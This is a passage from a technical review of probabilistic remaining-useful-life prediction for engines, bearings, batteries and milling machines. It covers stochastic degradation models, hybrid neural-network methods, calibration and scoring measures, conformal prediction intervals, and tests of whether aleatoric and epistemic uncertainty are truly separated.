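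A gamma process suits damage that can only grow, such as corrosion or a lengthening crack. Each flight adds a positive amount of damage that follows a gamma distribution, independently of the other flights. *Investigation on the capacity of deep learning to handle uncertainties* (Nguyen, Al Masry and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulas. With a shape of *a* per flight and a rate of *b*, the damage after *t* flights has mean *at*/*b* and variance *at*/*b*². Because damage never falls, the engine fails within *u* flights exactly when the damage added in those flights reaches *d*, so the probability of failure is the chance that a gamma variable with shape *au* and rate *b* is at least *d*. To match engine A's mean of 1 and variance of 4 per flight, *a* and *b* must be 0.25. Half of the flights would then add less than 0.2, and occasional flights would add large jumps. Real wear may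 not look like that, and a reading that falls even once rules the model out unless the engineer allows for sensor noise. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) uses the Wiener process for this reason, and adds that it can approximate steadily growing damage if the drift is large relative to the noise.

Particle filters help when the damage cannot be measured directly or the equations cannot be solved exactly. The software keeps thousands of particles, each a possible state of the machine, such as a damage of 58. At every step it moves each particle forward according to the damage model, with random noise, and calculates how probable the new sensor readings would be if that particle were right. Particles that fit the readings gain weight. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the software copies those and drops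 the rest. To forecast, it runs the particles forward without new readings and records when each one crosses the threshold. Widjiantoro and colleagues use a particle filter to infer what fraction of a simulated motor's winding has short-circuited from its currents and speed. In their forecast, the particles start with different amounts of damage but share the same average drift, so the spread of crossing times leaves out the uncertainty about the drift. Giving each particle its own drift would include that uncertainty.

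Hidden Markov models replace the damage scale with a few stages, from healthy to failed. The software can't observe the stage directly, so it infers the most probable one from the sensor readings, which have a different typical range in each stage. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of moving to the next stage doesn't depend on how long the machine has been in the current one, which is unrealistic for wear. A hidden semi-Markov model gives the time in each stage its own distribution, often a Weibull. The remaining life is then the time left in the current stage plus the time in the later ones. *Rethinking RUL Prediction* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou) uses an adaptive version that adjusts to the individual engine. If a stage usually lasts 30 flights and engine A leaves it after 20, the model also cuts the expected length of the next stage by a third.

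### How these models fail

All these models assume that damage will keep following the law the engineer chose. Widening the prior on the drift does not protect against a wrong law.

The most likely mistake is to assume that damage grows linearly when it speeds up. *Engine remaining useful life prediction model based on R-Vine copula* fitted Wiener processes with a curved trend, *t*<sup>*β*</sup>, to individual sensors from C-MAPSS. On FD001 the fitted *β* ranged from about 1.4 to 2.0 across five sensors, while a linear trend has a *β* of 1. Suppose engine A's damage really grows as *t*<sup>1.6</sup> and has reached 60 at flight 50. It will reach 100 at about flight 69, so the engine has about 19 flights left, not the predicted 37.5. Under the linear model, the probability of failure that early was only about 2%, even with the drift uncertainty included. Clark and colleagues warn that stochastic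 process models can give biased results if the mean trend is wrong.

*Remaining Useful Life Prediction Method for Stochastic Degrading Devices Considering Predictive Maintenance* describes an adaptive Wiener process that allows for changes in the rate of damage by letting the drift vary at random. If the variance of the drift grows by *κ*² per flight, this adds *κ*²*r*³/3 to the variance of the damage *r* flights ahead, so prediction intervals become much wider for long forecasts. The model follows a change in the drift sooner than one with constant drift, but it still doesn't predict that damage will accelerate.

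The prior can also be wrong for an unusual engine. If engine A has a fault that adds 3 units of damage per flight, the index will be 60 after 20 flights. The updated drift is only 1.33 units per flight, because the prior still has the weight of 100 flights of readings. The model predicts 30 more flights when about 13 remain. With a prior built from ordinary faults, the model underestimates drift more for faster faults.

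Fluctuations in the readings may come from the damage or only from the sensor. The Wiener process treats them as real changes in damage, while a general path model assumes a smooth curve for each unit, with independent measurement errors around it. *Estimating Residual Life Distributions of Complex Operational Systems* gives the update for a straight line with an uncertain slope. With one reading per flight and an error variance of 4, the standard deviation of engine A's slope after 50 flights would be 0.01, compared with 0.16 in the Wiener model. If the readings had risen steadily to 60, the forecast would be 33 more flights with a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with a total standard deviation of 12.8 in the Wiener model.

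Clark and colleagues accept that general path models can give intervals that are too narrow, but still recommend them in most cases because these models make it easier to account for physical laws and changing conditions. For engine A, the safer choice of model depends on what causes the fluctuations. If later flights can speed up or slow down the damage at random, a standard deviation of 0.7 flights is far too small.

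The predicted remaining life depends on the failure threshold as much as on the degradation path. If engine A fails at an index of 90, it has about 2 flights left at flight 80 instead of 11.5. Some failures also happen without gradual degradation. Gao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Method for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Bearing*, fitted an exponential damage curve to four training bearings, then updated its parameters from the readings of a fifth. One training bearing ran steadily and broke down without warning at its last reading. They left it out of the prior as unrepresentative, so the prior came from three bearings that had all worn gradually. A model built this way gives almost no probability to a sudden breakdown, though one of the four training bearings had one.

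Data from a single unit may not show which degradation process is right. In *LAST-RAG*, Park and Bae (2026) simulated Wiener and gamma paths and tested ten existing selection methods, most of which compare how well each model fits. Even with the first 70% of each path, the methods chose the right family only 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several methods seem to have put every path in the same family, so the set-up may have made the task harder than necessary.

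Park and Bae did better by giving a language model the path, a description of the machine and passages from the engineering literature. It chose correctly 97% of the time with the first 30% of the path, but only 75% of the time with the first 70%. The descriptions gave strong hints, such as that corrosion does not ordinarily decrease. An engineer should likewise consider what physically causes the damage before comparing fits.

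### Comparisons with neural networks

A neural network doesn't need an assumed degradation path, but it needs more failure records to train on. Nguyen and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated damage by comparing a fitted gamma process with four recurrent networks that output Weibull or lognormal distributions. They used 100 complete records for training and 100 for testing. When the damage came from a gamma process with a constant rate and little variation, the gamma model had a typical error of 5.5 time units, compared with 6.0 to 6.5 for the networks. With high variation, its error was 42.7, compared with 53.5 to 55.0 for the networks.

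With medium variation, the networks' errors were 19.9 to 24.0, compared with 29.9 for the gamma model. A correct model with well-estimated parameters shouldn't do that much worse, so the gamma model's parameters were probably fitted poorly. The gamma model couldn't make predictions on simulated Wiener paths because the damage sometimes decreased. The networks only needed retraining on these paths, and their errors were 4.4 to 4.6 when variation was low. The test favors the networks in one respect, because few operators have 100 complete records of the same fault.

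In 2025, Salinas-Camus and colleagues compared the two approaches on C-MAPSS. Their network was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that reads each sensor window both forwards and backwards. It used nine sensors, output a mean and a standard deviation, and estimated epistemic uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. The other model was the adaptive hidden semi-Markov model, with seven stages and a single sensor. Both learned from 64 FD001 engines. Salinas-Camus and colleagues then tested them on 16 other FD001 engines and on engines from FD003, some of which have fan faults that neither model had seen:

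| Test engines | Model | Typical error (flights) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | Bidirectional LSTM | 33.7 | 98% |
| FD001 | Hidden semi-Markov | 34.5 | 97% |
| FD003 | Bidirectional LSTM | 82.9 | 72% |
| FD003 | Hidden semi-Markov | 81.9 | 82% |

These errors are much larger than the 12 to 15 flights common on FD001, partly because the models had to make predictions throughout each engine's life. The two models were about equally accurate on familiar engines, but the semi-Markov model's errors varied half as much from engine to engine. Both were badly wrong on FD003. The semi-Markov model's intervals had somewhat better coverage there, but 82% is well below the intended 95%, so adapting to each engine didn't make up for an unfamiliar fault.

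The network did better than the semi-Markov model on FD003 by another measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole predicted distribution lies from the true value. Lower scores are better. The network scored 14.7 on FD003, almost the same as on FD001, while the semi-Markov model's score rose from 19.5 on FD001 to 46.3 on FD003. A score of 14.7 is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 83 flights, so the coverage figures are probably more reliable.

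Salinas-Camus and colleagues also removed training engines five at a time. The network's error rose noticeably once fewer than 14 engines remained, whereas the semi-Markov model's error stayed fairly stable until only two were left. This is a strong argument for using the older kind of model in a small fleet. But their semi-Markov model estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so a planner could not tell from its forecast that it had been trained on only two engines.

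### Combining degradation models with networks

One way to combine the approaches is to summarise the sensor data with a network and model the lifetime with a stochastic process. For engine A, the network could turn the 14 sensor readings into a damage index that follows a Wiener process, or output the drift and diffusion directly. *Degradation Modeling and RUL Prediction of Hot Rolling Work Rolls* uses a similar method for steel-mill rolls, obtaining the parameters of a Wiener process from monitored features and putting them into the first-passage density.

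The forecast is then always positive and becomes narrower near the threshold, and the engineer can still update the drift with data from the individual machine. The index is the weak point, because if the network was trained only on compressor wear, the index may hardly change when the fan fails. The Wiener process would then forecast a long life. Physics-informed Bayesian networks instead build a physical law into the network's training.

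Belaunzaran, Nappa and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, divide the work by the engine's condition. Their hybrid is meant to avoid the misleading confidence that capped labels produce for healthy engines. It uses a Weibull survival model while the engine is healthy and a network once it degrades. The Weibull model knows only the engine's age. If *S* is the survival function and the engine has already flown *t*<sub>0</sub> flights, the expected remaining life is

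∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *S*(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *x*) d*x* / *S*(*t*<sub>0</sub>).

The network is an LSTM that outputs a mean and a variance and uses Monte Carlo dropout. It learns only from degraded engines, with a modified Gaussian loss that triples the weight of the squared error when the prediction is too late.

An autoencoder decides how much weight each model gets. This is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns only from engines with more than 150 flights left, so its reconstruction error rises as an engine stops looking healthy. A smooth function converts the error into a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which reaches 0.5 when the error is three standard deviations above the healthy average. If the Weibull model predicts a mean *μ*<sub>W</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>W</sub>², and the network predicts *μ*<sub>N</sub> and *σ*<sub>N</sub>², the combined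 forecast has

mean = (1 − *w*)*μ*<sub>W</sub> + *wμ*<sub>N</sub>,

variance = (1 − *w*)*σ*<sub>W</sub>² + *wσ*<sub>N</sub>² + *w*(1 − *w*)(*μ*<sub>W</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>)².

Suppose *w* is 0.5 for engine A, the Weibull model predicts 80 flights with a standard deviation of 30, and the network predicts 40 with a standard deviation of 7. The combined forecast is 60 flights with a standard deviation of about 30, and the disagreement between the models supplies nearly half of the variance. If the network's standard deviation were 2, the result would hardly change. Multiplying the two distributions, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, does not protect the forecast in this way from a network standard deviation that is too small. Belaunzaran and colleagues rejected that kind of combination because they did not trust the network's variance outside the degraded range.

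The typical errors, in flights, were:

| Subset | Weibull alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 37.8 | 30.8 | 20.9 |
| FD002 | 40.1 | 38.4 | 30.5 |
| FD003 | 60.4 | 31.2 | 24.3 |
| FD004 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 46.4 |

The hybrid was the most accurate on three subsets. The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage, because it had to predict for healthy engines after training only on degraded ones. On FD004, which has two fault types and six flight conditions, the hybrid was less accurate than the network alone. Belaunzaran and colleagues suggest that a single Weibull curve cannot describe several kinds of failure. They also say that networks built for accuracy alone do much better, with errors of about 8 flights.

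On FD001 the hybrid's intervals contained 85% of the true lifetimes, compared with 24% for the network alone. Whether 85% is too high or too low depends on the intended coverage. Belaunzaran and colleagues mention 95% as an example, but their charts show one standard deviation either side of the prediction, which would cover about 68% of a normal distribution. The Weibull model alone covered close to that, 65% to 73% on the four subsets. If the reported intervals are one standard deviation either side, the hybrid's are too wide on FD001.

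Neither model in the hybrid is reliable for a fault absent from the training data. The autoencoder's error rises for any reading unlike a healthy engine's, whatever the cause. If engine A's fan fails and the training engines had only compressor wear, this error will probably shift the weight to the network, which was not trained on fan failures either.

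## Scoring and calibrating the predicted distribution

An engineer can compare a single predicted number with the engine's actual failure date, but a predicted distribution is harder to check because almost any failure date is possible under it. If engine A is forecast to last 40 flights with a standard deviation of 7.2 and then lasts 50, the engineer can't tell from that result alone whether the forecast was good. The engineer has to score many forecasts, for engines whose failure dates are known and whose data were not used in training.

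### Coverage, calibration error and sharpness

Interval coverage is the share of true lifetimes that fall inside the predicted intervals. If 17 of 20 test engines fail inside their 90% intervals, the coverage is 85%. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the standard error with *n* engines and a true coverage of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 6.7 percentage points for 20 engines at 90%. Reducing it to one point would take 900 engines. Thousands of windows from the same 20 engines would reduce it much less.

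Coverage tests one probability level, while calibration error tests many. For each level *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, the engineer finds the date by which each engine should have failed with that probability, and counts the fraction *p̂*<sub>*j*</sub> of engines that did. Basora and colleagues summarise the differences over *m* levels as

√[(1/*m*) Σ (*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *p̂*<sub>*j*</sub>)²].

If 20% of engines fail by their 10% dates, 50% by their 50% dates and 80% by their 90% dates, the calibration error is 0.08. The network is overconfident, because twice as many engines as expected fail in each tail. If the observed fractions were 0%, 50% and 100%, the network would be underconfident, but the calibration error would still be 0.08. An engineer needs to plot the fractions to tell which problem the network has.

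If a model ignores the sensors and gives every engine the fleet's overall distribution of remaining lives, its forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, but a planner can't use them to decide which engine to remove. Sharpness measures how narrow the forecasts are. Basora and colleagues compute it as the square root of the average predicted variance, so lower is better. Two engines with predicted standard deviations of 5 and 15 flights have a sharpness of 11.2, more than the plain average of 10, because squaring gives the wide forecast more weight. Sharpness doesn't depend on the true lifetimes, so a network that predicts a standard deviation of 1 flight for every engine gets an excellent score.

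### Likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score

Two other measures combine accuracy and spread in one number. The negative log-likelihood is the Gaussian training loss computed on test engines. The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole predicted curve with the outcome:

∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*x* ≥ *y*)]² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the predicted probability of failure by *x* flights, *y* is the true remaining life, and 1(*x* ≥ *y*) is 0 before the failure and 1 from then on. The score is in flights, and for a model that outputs a single number it equals the absolute error. If the forecast is normal and *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, the integral becomes

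*σ*[*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2*φ*(*z*) − 1/√π],

where Φ and *φ* are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. For an engine with a forecast of 40 flights that lasts 50, the results are as follows, leaving out the constant in the likelihood:

| Predicted standard deviation | 95% interval | Contains 50? | Negative log-likelihood | Continuous ranked probability score |
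|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 to 44 | No | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| 7.2 | 26 to 54 | Yes | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1 to 79 | Yes | 3.1 | 6.6 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They can still rank two imperfect models differently. The likelihood penalises a confident miss far more heavily. In a test of 20 engines, one miss like the one in the top row adds about 0.5 to the average, enough to move a method from first place to last. The continuous ranked probability score gives more weight to engines with long lives ahead. A correct normal forecast has an expected score of 0.56*σ*, so an engine with a standard deviation of 30 flights adds 17 to the total and one with a standard deviation of 3 adds only 1.7. The average can therefore hide poor forecasts close to failure, where they matter most.

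A poor value of either score can come from an inaccurate mean or from a spread that is too small or too large, so an engineer also needs the coverage and sharpness to find the cause, preferably for each stage of the equipment's life.

### The 2023 benchmark on simulated engines

The benchmark by Basora and colleagues is the broadest comparison of these measures on engine data. They used 54 N-CMAPSS engines, 33 for training and validation and 21 for testing. All six methods used the same convolutional network design, which had come second in a 2021 prognostics contest. They tried 60 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the final training with different random seeds. They built each deep ensemble from five of the separately trained heteroscedastic networks. The three variational methods are versions of Bayes by Backprop.

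| Method | Typical error (flights) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Sharpness (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.2 | 2.37 | 0.063 | 10.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 2.40 | 0.071 | 11.3 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 8.3 | 2.52 | 0.049 | 8.7 |
| Variational, radial | 8.6 | 3.18 | 0.051 | 9.5 |
| Variational, local reparameterisation | 8.6 | 4.55 | 0.076 | 9.0 |
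| Variational, Flipout | 8.2 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 8.6 |

The methods' errors barely differed, so the choice between them depends on their uncertainty estimates, and different measures of those estimates favour different methods. The ensemble and dropout had the best likelihoods but were underconfident. Their sharpness was about a third larger than their typical error, whereas the two would be about equal if the predicted variances were right. The plain heteroscedastic network had the best calibration error. Flipout and local reparameterisation were overconfident.

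Flipout's likelihood is poor even though its average sharpness of 8.6 flights is close to its typical error of 8.2, because its forecasts were too narrow for some engines and too wide for others. Much of the poor score comes from one engine, for which the variational networks made very narrow forecasts that were wrong. Basora and colleagues suspect the cause was a training engine with similar-looking wear but a different lifetime.

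Calibration also varied between groups of engines. On short-haul engines, the heteroscedastic and variational networks were very well calibrated, while the ensemble and dropout were underconfident. On long-haul engines, which supplied 62% of the training windows, the heteroscedastic and variational networks were severely overconfident. The overall calibration error of 0.049 is therefore not a reliable guide for an airline that flies only long routes. Engines with fan faults were the hardest to predict, with a typical error of 11.4 flights averaged over the methods. They still had the lowest calibration error, 0.034, because their forecasts were also the widest.

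Errors and predicted spreads generally shrank as engines aged, but the ensemble's spread began to grow again at about 70% of life. The variational networks' calibration error and likelihood worsened sharply at the very end, when planners most need accurate forecasts. All six methods did well at ranking their forecasts by reliability. When Basora and colleagues discarded the forecasts with the largest predicted variance, the error on the rest fell by a similar amount for every method.

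This ranking failed for three engines with unfamiliar wear. Their forecasts had large errors and poor calibration, yet every method assigned them slightly less uncertainty than it assigned the other engines. The scores in the table don't show this because they average these three engines with 18 others.

### Recalibration on held-out engines

If forecasts are consistently too narrow or too wide, an engineer can correct them without retraining the network. The simplest correction is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by one constant, which Jordahn and colleagues found effective after variance collapse. The best constant under the Gaussian likelihood is the root mean square of the ratios of error to predicted standard deviation on held-out engines. If these ratios are 0.5, −1, 2, −2.5 and 1.5 for five engines, the constant is 1.66, and engine A's standard deviation would rise from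 7.2 flights to about 12.

Five engines are too few to estimate the constant, because its typical error is about 32% with five engines, compared with 10% with fifty. The engines used to estimate it must also be separate from those used for training and for the final test.

A more flexible repair adjusts each probability level separately. If 20% of held-out engines fail by the dates to which the network assigned a 10% chance of failure, the engineer relabels those dates as 20%. This can correct a skewed distribution, but estimating the tails requires many failures.

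Neither repair changes how the forecasts rank by certainty, and neither can fix a network that is well calibrated on short routes but overconfident on long ones. A single constant would make the intervals too wide on short routes and leave them too narrow on long ones. Using a separate constant for each type of route would solve this but would split a small set of engines further.

### Conformal prediction

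Conformal prediction also uses errors on held-out engines, but it comes with a guarantee about coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which describes it as a way to add uncertainty estimates to a prediction model that already works well. The usual version for RUL, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

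1. Train the network on some of the engines.
2. Predict the RUL of *n* other engines, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an interval meant to cover a share 1 − *α* of true values, take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. Give each new engine the interval from *q* flights below its prediction to *q* flights above.

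With 19 calibration engines and a 90% target, the interval's half-width is the 18th smallest calibration error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 16 flights, engine A's interval is 40 ± 16 flights.

The method works because the new engine's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order when it joins the 19 others. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th is therefore at least 18 in 20. This result requires the engines to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It does not require a normal distribution or an accurate network, though an inaccurate network gives a large *q*. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the formal result that, for exchangeable data, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − *α*.

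The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an engineer might draw. With sets of 19 engines, the coverage on future engines varies around 90% from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration engines, a 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99. An engineer who sets aside 10% of 33 engines has only three for calibration, which is too few for any level above 75%.

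The basic method gives every engine an interval of the same width, whether it has 10 flights left or 100. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* describes two ways to vary the width. The first divides each calibration error by the predicted spread for that engine, then multiplies *q* by the new engine's predicted spread. The second, conformalized quantile regression, uses a network that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. A calibration engine's error is the distance by which its true life falls outside those quantiles, or a negative number if it falls inside. If engine A's quantiles are 28 and 52 flights and *q* is 5, the interval becomes 23 to 57. A negative *q* shrinks the interval.

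That study tested both remedies on all four C-MAPSS subsets with a convolutional network and a tree-based model, and set aside 10% of the engines for calibration. Quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals on average. Dividing by the predicted spread often helped, especially on the subsets with six flight conditions. A version that gave more weight to calibration readings from a similar point in an engine's life had the best average coverage.

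### Correlated windows and changed conditions

Engineers often break the assumption of exchangeability by using every window of every calibration engine. Suppose that ten engines supply 200 windows each, and that the network makes the same error throughout an engine's life. The calibration set then has 2,000 members but only ten different errors. A 95% interval would use the largest of them. A new engine has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding that error, so the true coverage is 91%. When the interval fails, it fails at every flight of that engine's life. The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to use one randomly chosen window from each calibration engine, which reduces *n* to ten.

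Liu (2026), in *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, measured the effect on about 100,000 charging cycles from 124 lithium-ion battery cells. The intervals predicted each cell's health one cycle ahead, with a target coverage of 90%, and Liu split the data by cell. Coverage over all test cycles was 90.6%, but 28% of the cells had coverage below 85%, and the worst cell in a typical split had 64%. On the data set's official split, the worst cell's intervals contained the true value on only 1.4% of its cycles. An operator who replaces one cell at a time needs coverage for each cell, which the guarantee does not provide.

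Liu then gave more weight to calibration cells that resembled the test cell, which raised coverage from 75% to 83% for the cell at the tenth percentile and from 64% to 69% for the worst cell. The number of different cells available for calibration limited the improvement, and extra cycles from the same cells did not help.

Changed conditions break exchangeability more severely, because the calibration engines no longer resemble the ones in service. When Liu calibrated on battery cells tested in 2017 and predicted cells tested in 2018 under other charging protocols, overall coverage fell to 80%. Weighting similar cells more heavily lowered it to 58%, because cells that looked alike early did not have prediction errors of similar size. Intervals calibrated on these cells contained only 29% of the true values for cells of a different chemistry.

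Lawal and colleagues found the same pattern on their seven engineering data sets. The conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on familiar data, against a target of 95%. After the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%, and the study found no consistent difference in rank between them. The twelfth is weighted conformal prediction, which gave no interval for some FD003 flights. It corrects for a change in operating conditions if the new range overlaps the old one. After a severe shift, however, it gave no interval for 85% of the points, so a planner would need another way to make most of the decisions.

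### Recent tests on engines, bearings and milling machines

Diao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals*, applied conformalized quantile regression to C-MAPSS. Their recurrent network predicted the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so the target coverage was 80%. They trained and tested it within and across two subsets, FD001 with one flight condition and FD002 with six. The results are averages over three training runs:

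| Trained on | Tested on | Typical error (flights) | Coverage before and after calibration | Interval width before and after (flights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | FD001 | 16.2 | 59% → 80% | 22.8 → 33.8 |
| FD002 | FD002 | 18.3 | 72% → 79% | 33.3 → 37.2 |
| FD001 | FD002 | 21.8 | 70% → 81% | 43.1 → 51.0 |
| FD002 | FD001 | 17.6 | 59% → 80% | 25.2 → 40.9 |

The network's raw intervals were too narrow even on familiar engines, and calibration widened them to reach the target coverage. The median prediction did not change, so neither did the typical error.

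The results in the last two rows, for changed conditions, depend on labelled failures from the new conditions. Diao and colleagues retrained the network on a small set of engines from the target subset and drew the calibration data from that set as well. Without retraining and calibration, coverage was 26% in both directions, and typical errors were about 50 flights. An airline that moves engine A to new routes would at first have no labelled failures from those routes.

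Diao and colleagues also compared their method with others on FD001. A deep ensemble covered 88% of true lifetimes with intervals 49 flights wide, and Monte Carlo dropout covered 64% with intervals 21 flights wide. Conformal calibration works with any predictor, but the dropout network's 64% coverage suggests that it was not calibrated this way. It would have been fairer to calibrate all the methods before comparing interval widths.

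Qu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interval Prediction of Remaining Useful Life Based on Uncertainty Quantification*, used real bearings run to failure on a test rig. They gave a variational convolutional network a mean and a variance output and compared its intervals with those of other networks on one test bearing. Lifetimes are scaled from 0 to 1:

| Method | Typical error | Coverage | Average width |
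|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network with variance output | 0.089 | 96% | 0.37 |
| Variational network without variance output | 0.098 | 75% | 0.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout without variance output | 0.090 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary network with variance output | 0.125 | 73% | 0.27 |

Qu and colleagues don't give the intended coverage. If it was 95%, their network was well calibrated and the others were badly overconfident, but if it was 80%, theirs was too cautious and the others were not far off. A 95% interval for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.089 would be 0.35 wide, so 95% is the likelier target. Even then, the comparison mostly shows that the other intervals needed widening. The dropout network was almost as accurate, and widening its intervals by a factor of about 2.2 would have made them as wide as the best method's. Recalibration on held-out bearings might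 have removed most of the difference in coverage. The comparison also uses only one bearing, so the coverage figures describe many readings from one failure.

Karlsson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remaining Useful Life with Sparse Measurement Data*, worked with factory machines. Technicians had checked eight milling machines between 2013 and 2022 with a ball-bar, a sensor that measures how far a machine strays from a perfect circle. The checks were irregular, so Karlsson and colleagues filled in weekly values by drawing straight lines between them. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of 100 networks on three test failures, with remaining lives capped at 26 weeks:

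| Test failure | Measure | Dropout | Variational | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later fault on the same machine | Typical error (weeks) | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| | Continuous ranked probability score | 0.80 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Fault on another machine, first pair | Typical error (weeks) | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| | Continuous ranked probability score | 10.6 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Fault on another machine, second pair | Typical error (weeks) | 3.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
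| | Continuous ranked probability score | 2.1 | 10.8 | 1.6 |

The ensemble also had the best or equal best result on a separate calibration score in all three tests, but it took about 100 times as long to train as dropout. These results are weak evidence for a general ranking, because each test covers one failure and the first has only nine weekly predictions. The scores of 10.6 for the first pair are hard to reconcile with the average absolute error of about 5.3 weeks. For normal forecasts, a gap that large would require standard deviations of at least 22 weeks on a scale that stops at 26. The weekly values are a larger problem, because a value between two checks depends on the later check. The networks therefore received information that a planner would not yet have.

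### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

All of these measures use only the total predictive distribution. Engines A and B have the same mean and total variance, but most of engine A's variance is aleatoric and most of engine B's is epistemic. If their forecasts are treated as normal and both engines last equally long, they get the same score on every measure.

Recalibration doesn't determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance either. Suppose held-out engines show that engine A's total variance should be 100 instead of 52.4. Multiplying both parts by the same factor gives an aleatoric variance of 69.5 and an epistemic variance of 30.5. Raising only the epistemic part gives 36.4 and 63.6, and raising only the aleatoric part gives 84 and 16. All three splits give the same intervals and calibration. A conformal interval isn't divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts,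 because *q* comes from the total error.

The networks in the ball-bar study had a single output and did not estimate noise, so the ensemble's spread came entirely from disagreement between its members. The spread was still well calibrated on two of the three failures. Treating it as purely epistemic would imply that more data could remove all of the uncertainty, including the random variation between failures.

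The bearing study has a similar difficulty. Qu and colleagues describe the epistemic part as small compared with the aleatoric part, but their variational network's intervals were 1.4 times as wide as those of the ordinary network with a variance output, which means nearly twice the variance. Either the epistemic part was not small, or variational training also increased the variance output, perhaps by making the network memorise less. The 96% coverage is compatible with both explanations.

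Basora and colleagues recommend dropout or the radial variational network for tasks that need aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. But they examined the split for only two engines, one easy to predict and one hard. Their table of scores doesn't test whether the split is correct, since swapping the two labels would leave every score unchanged.

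## Testing whether the split is real

An engineer can test how a network divides its total uncertainty by changing one kind of uncertainty, retraining the network and seeing which estimate changes. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) say that each estimate should follow its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and should not respond to the other kind (orthogonality).

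Consistency alone does not show that the split is real. Suppose a faulty program reports the total variance twice, so engine A gets 52.4 for both the aleatoric and the epistemic part. Noisier data would still raise the aleatoric figure, and a smaller training set would still raise the epistemic figure, as they should. The engineer finds the fault only by checking whether the other figure stayed the same. *JANUS* (2026), which introduces a method for generating tabular data, reports two consistent results that such a faulty program could also produce. The epistemic estimate fell by 47% as the training set grew from 40% to 100% of a small wine data set, and the aleatoric estimate rose by 190% in a region of another data set where the researchers had corrupted half of the labels.

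### Four tests and their expected results

The following changes should have different effects on a true split:

| Change | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the sensor readings | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Remove whole engines from the training data | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Leave one failure mode out of the training data | No reliable change | Rises on engines with that failure mode |
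| Change a setting that adds no information, such as the dropout rate | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Engine A has an aleatoric variance of 36.4 and an epistemic variance of 16. If the added noise introduces an error with a standard deviation of about 3 flights into the network's estimate of wear, the aleatoric variance should rise by 9, to 45.4. If the engineer removes half of the training engines, the epistemic variance should roughly double to 32, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of engines averaged.

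The engineer must add noise to the training data as well as the new readings. If the network trains only on clean readings, noisy ones will be unfamiliar, so its epistemic estimate ought to rise too. When removing engines, the engineer should train for more passes through the smaller data set, as de Jong and colleagues did, because otherwise the network may be undertrained. Repeating each test with different random seeds shows how much the estimates vary when nothing else changes.

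Adding noise should raise the epistemic estimate slightly. Suppose the lifetimes of 33 engines have a variance of 400. The variance of their estimated average is 400/33, or about 12. If noise doubles the variance of the lifetimes to 800, the variance of the average also doubles, to about 24. A correct epistemic estimate therefore rises by about 12 while the aleatoric estimate rises by 400. The engineer should compare the sizes of the two increases rather than expect the epistemic one to be zero.

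### Adding noise

Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, ran the noise test on a Bayesian network that estimates the oil temperature inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. The network is physics-informed, so its training also penalises answers that violate the heat equation. A separate formula converts the temperatures into ageing of the transformer's insulation. They added random noise of 2%, 4% and 6% of the largest reading to the temperature and load measurements. The aleatoric estimate rose at each step, while the epistemic estimate stayed about the same.

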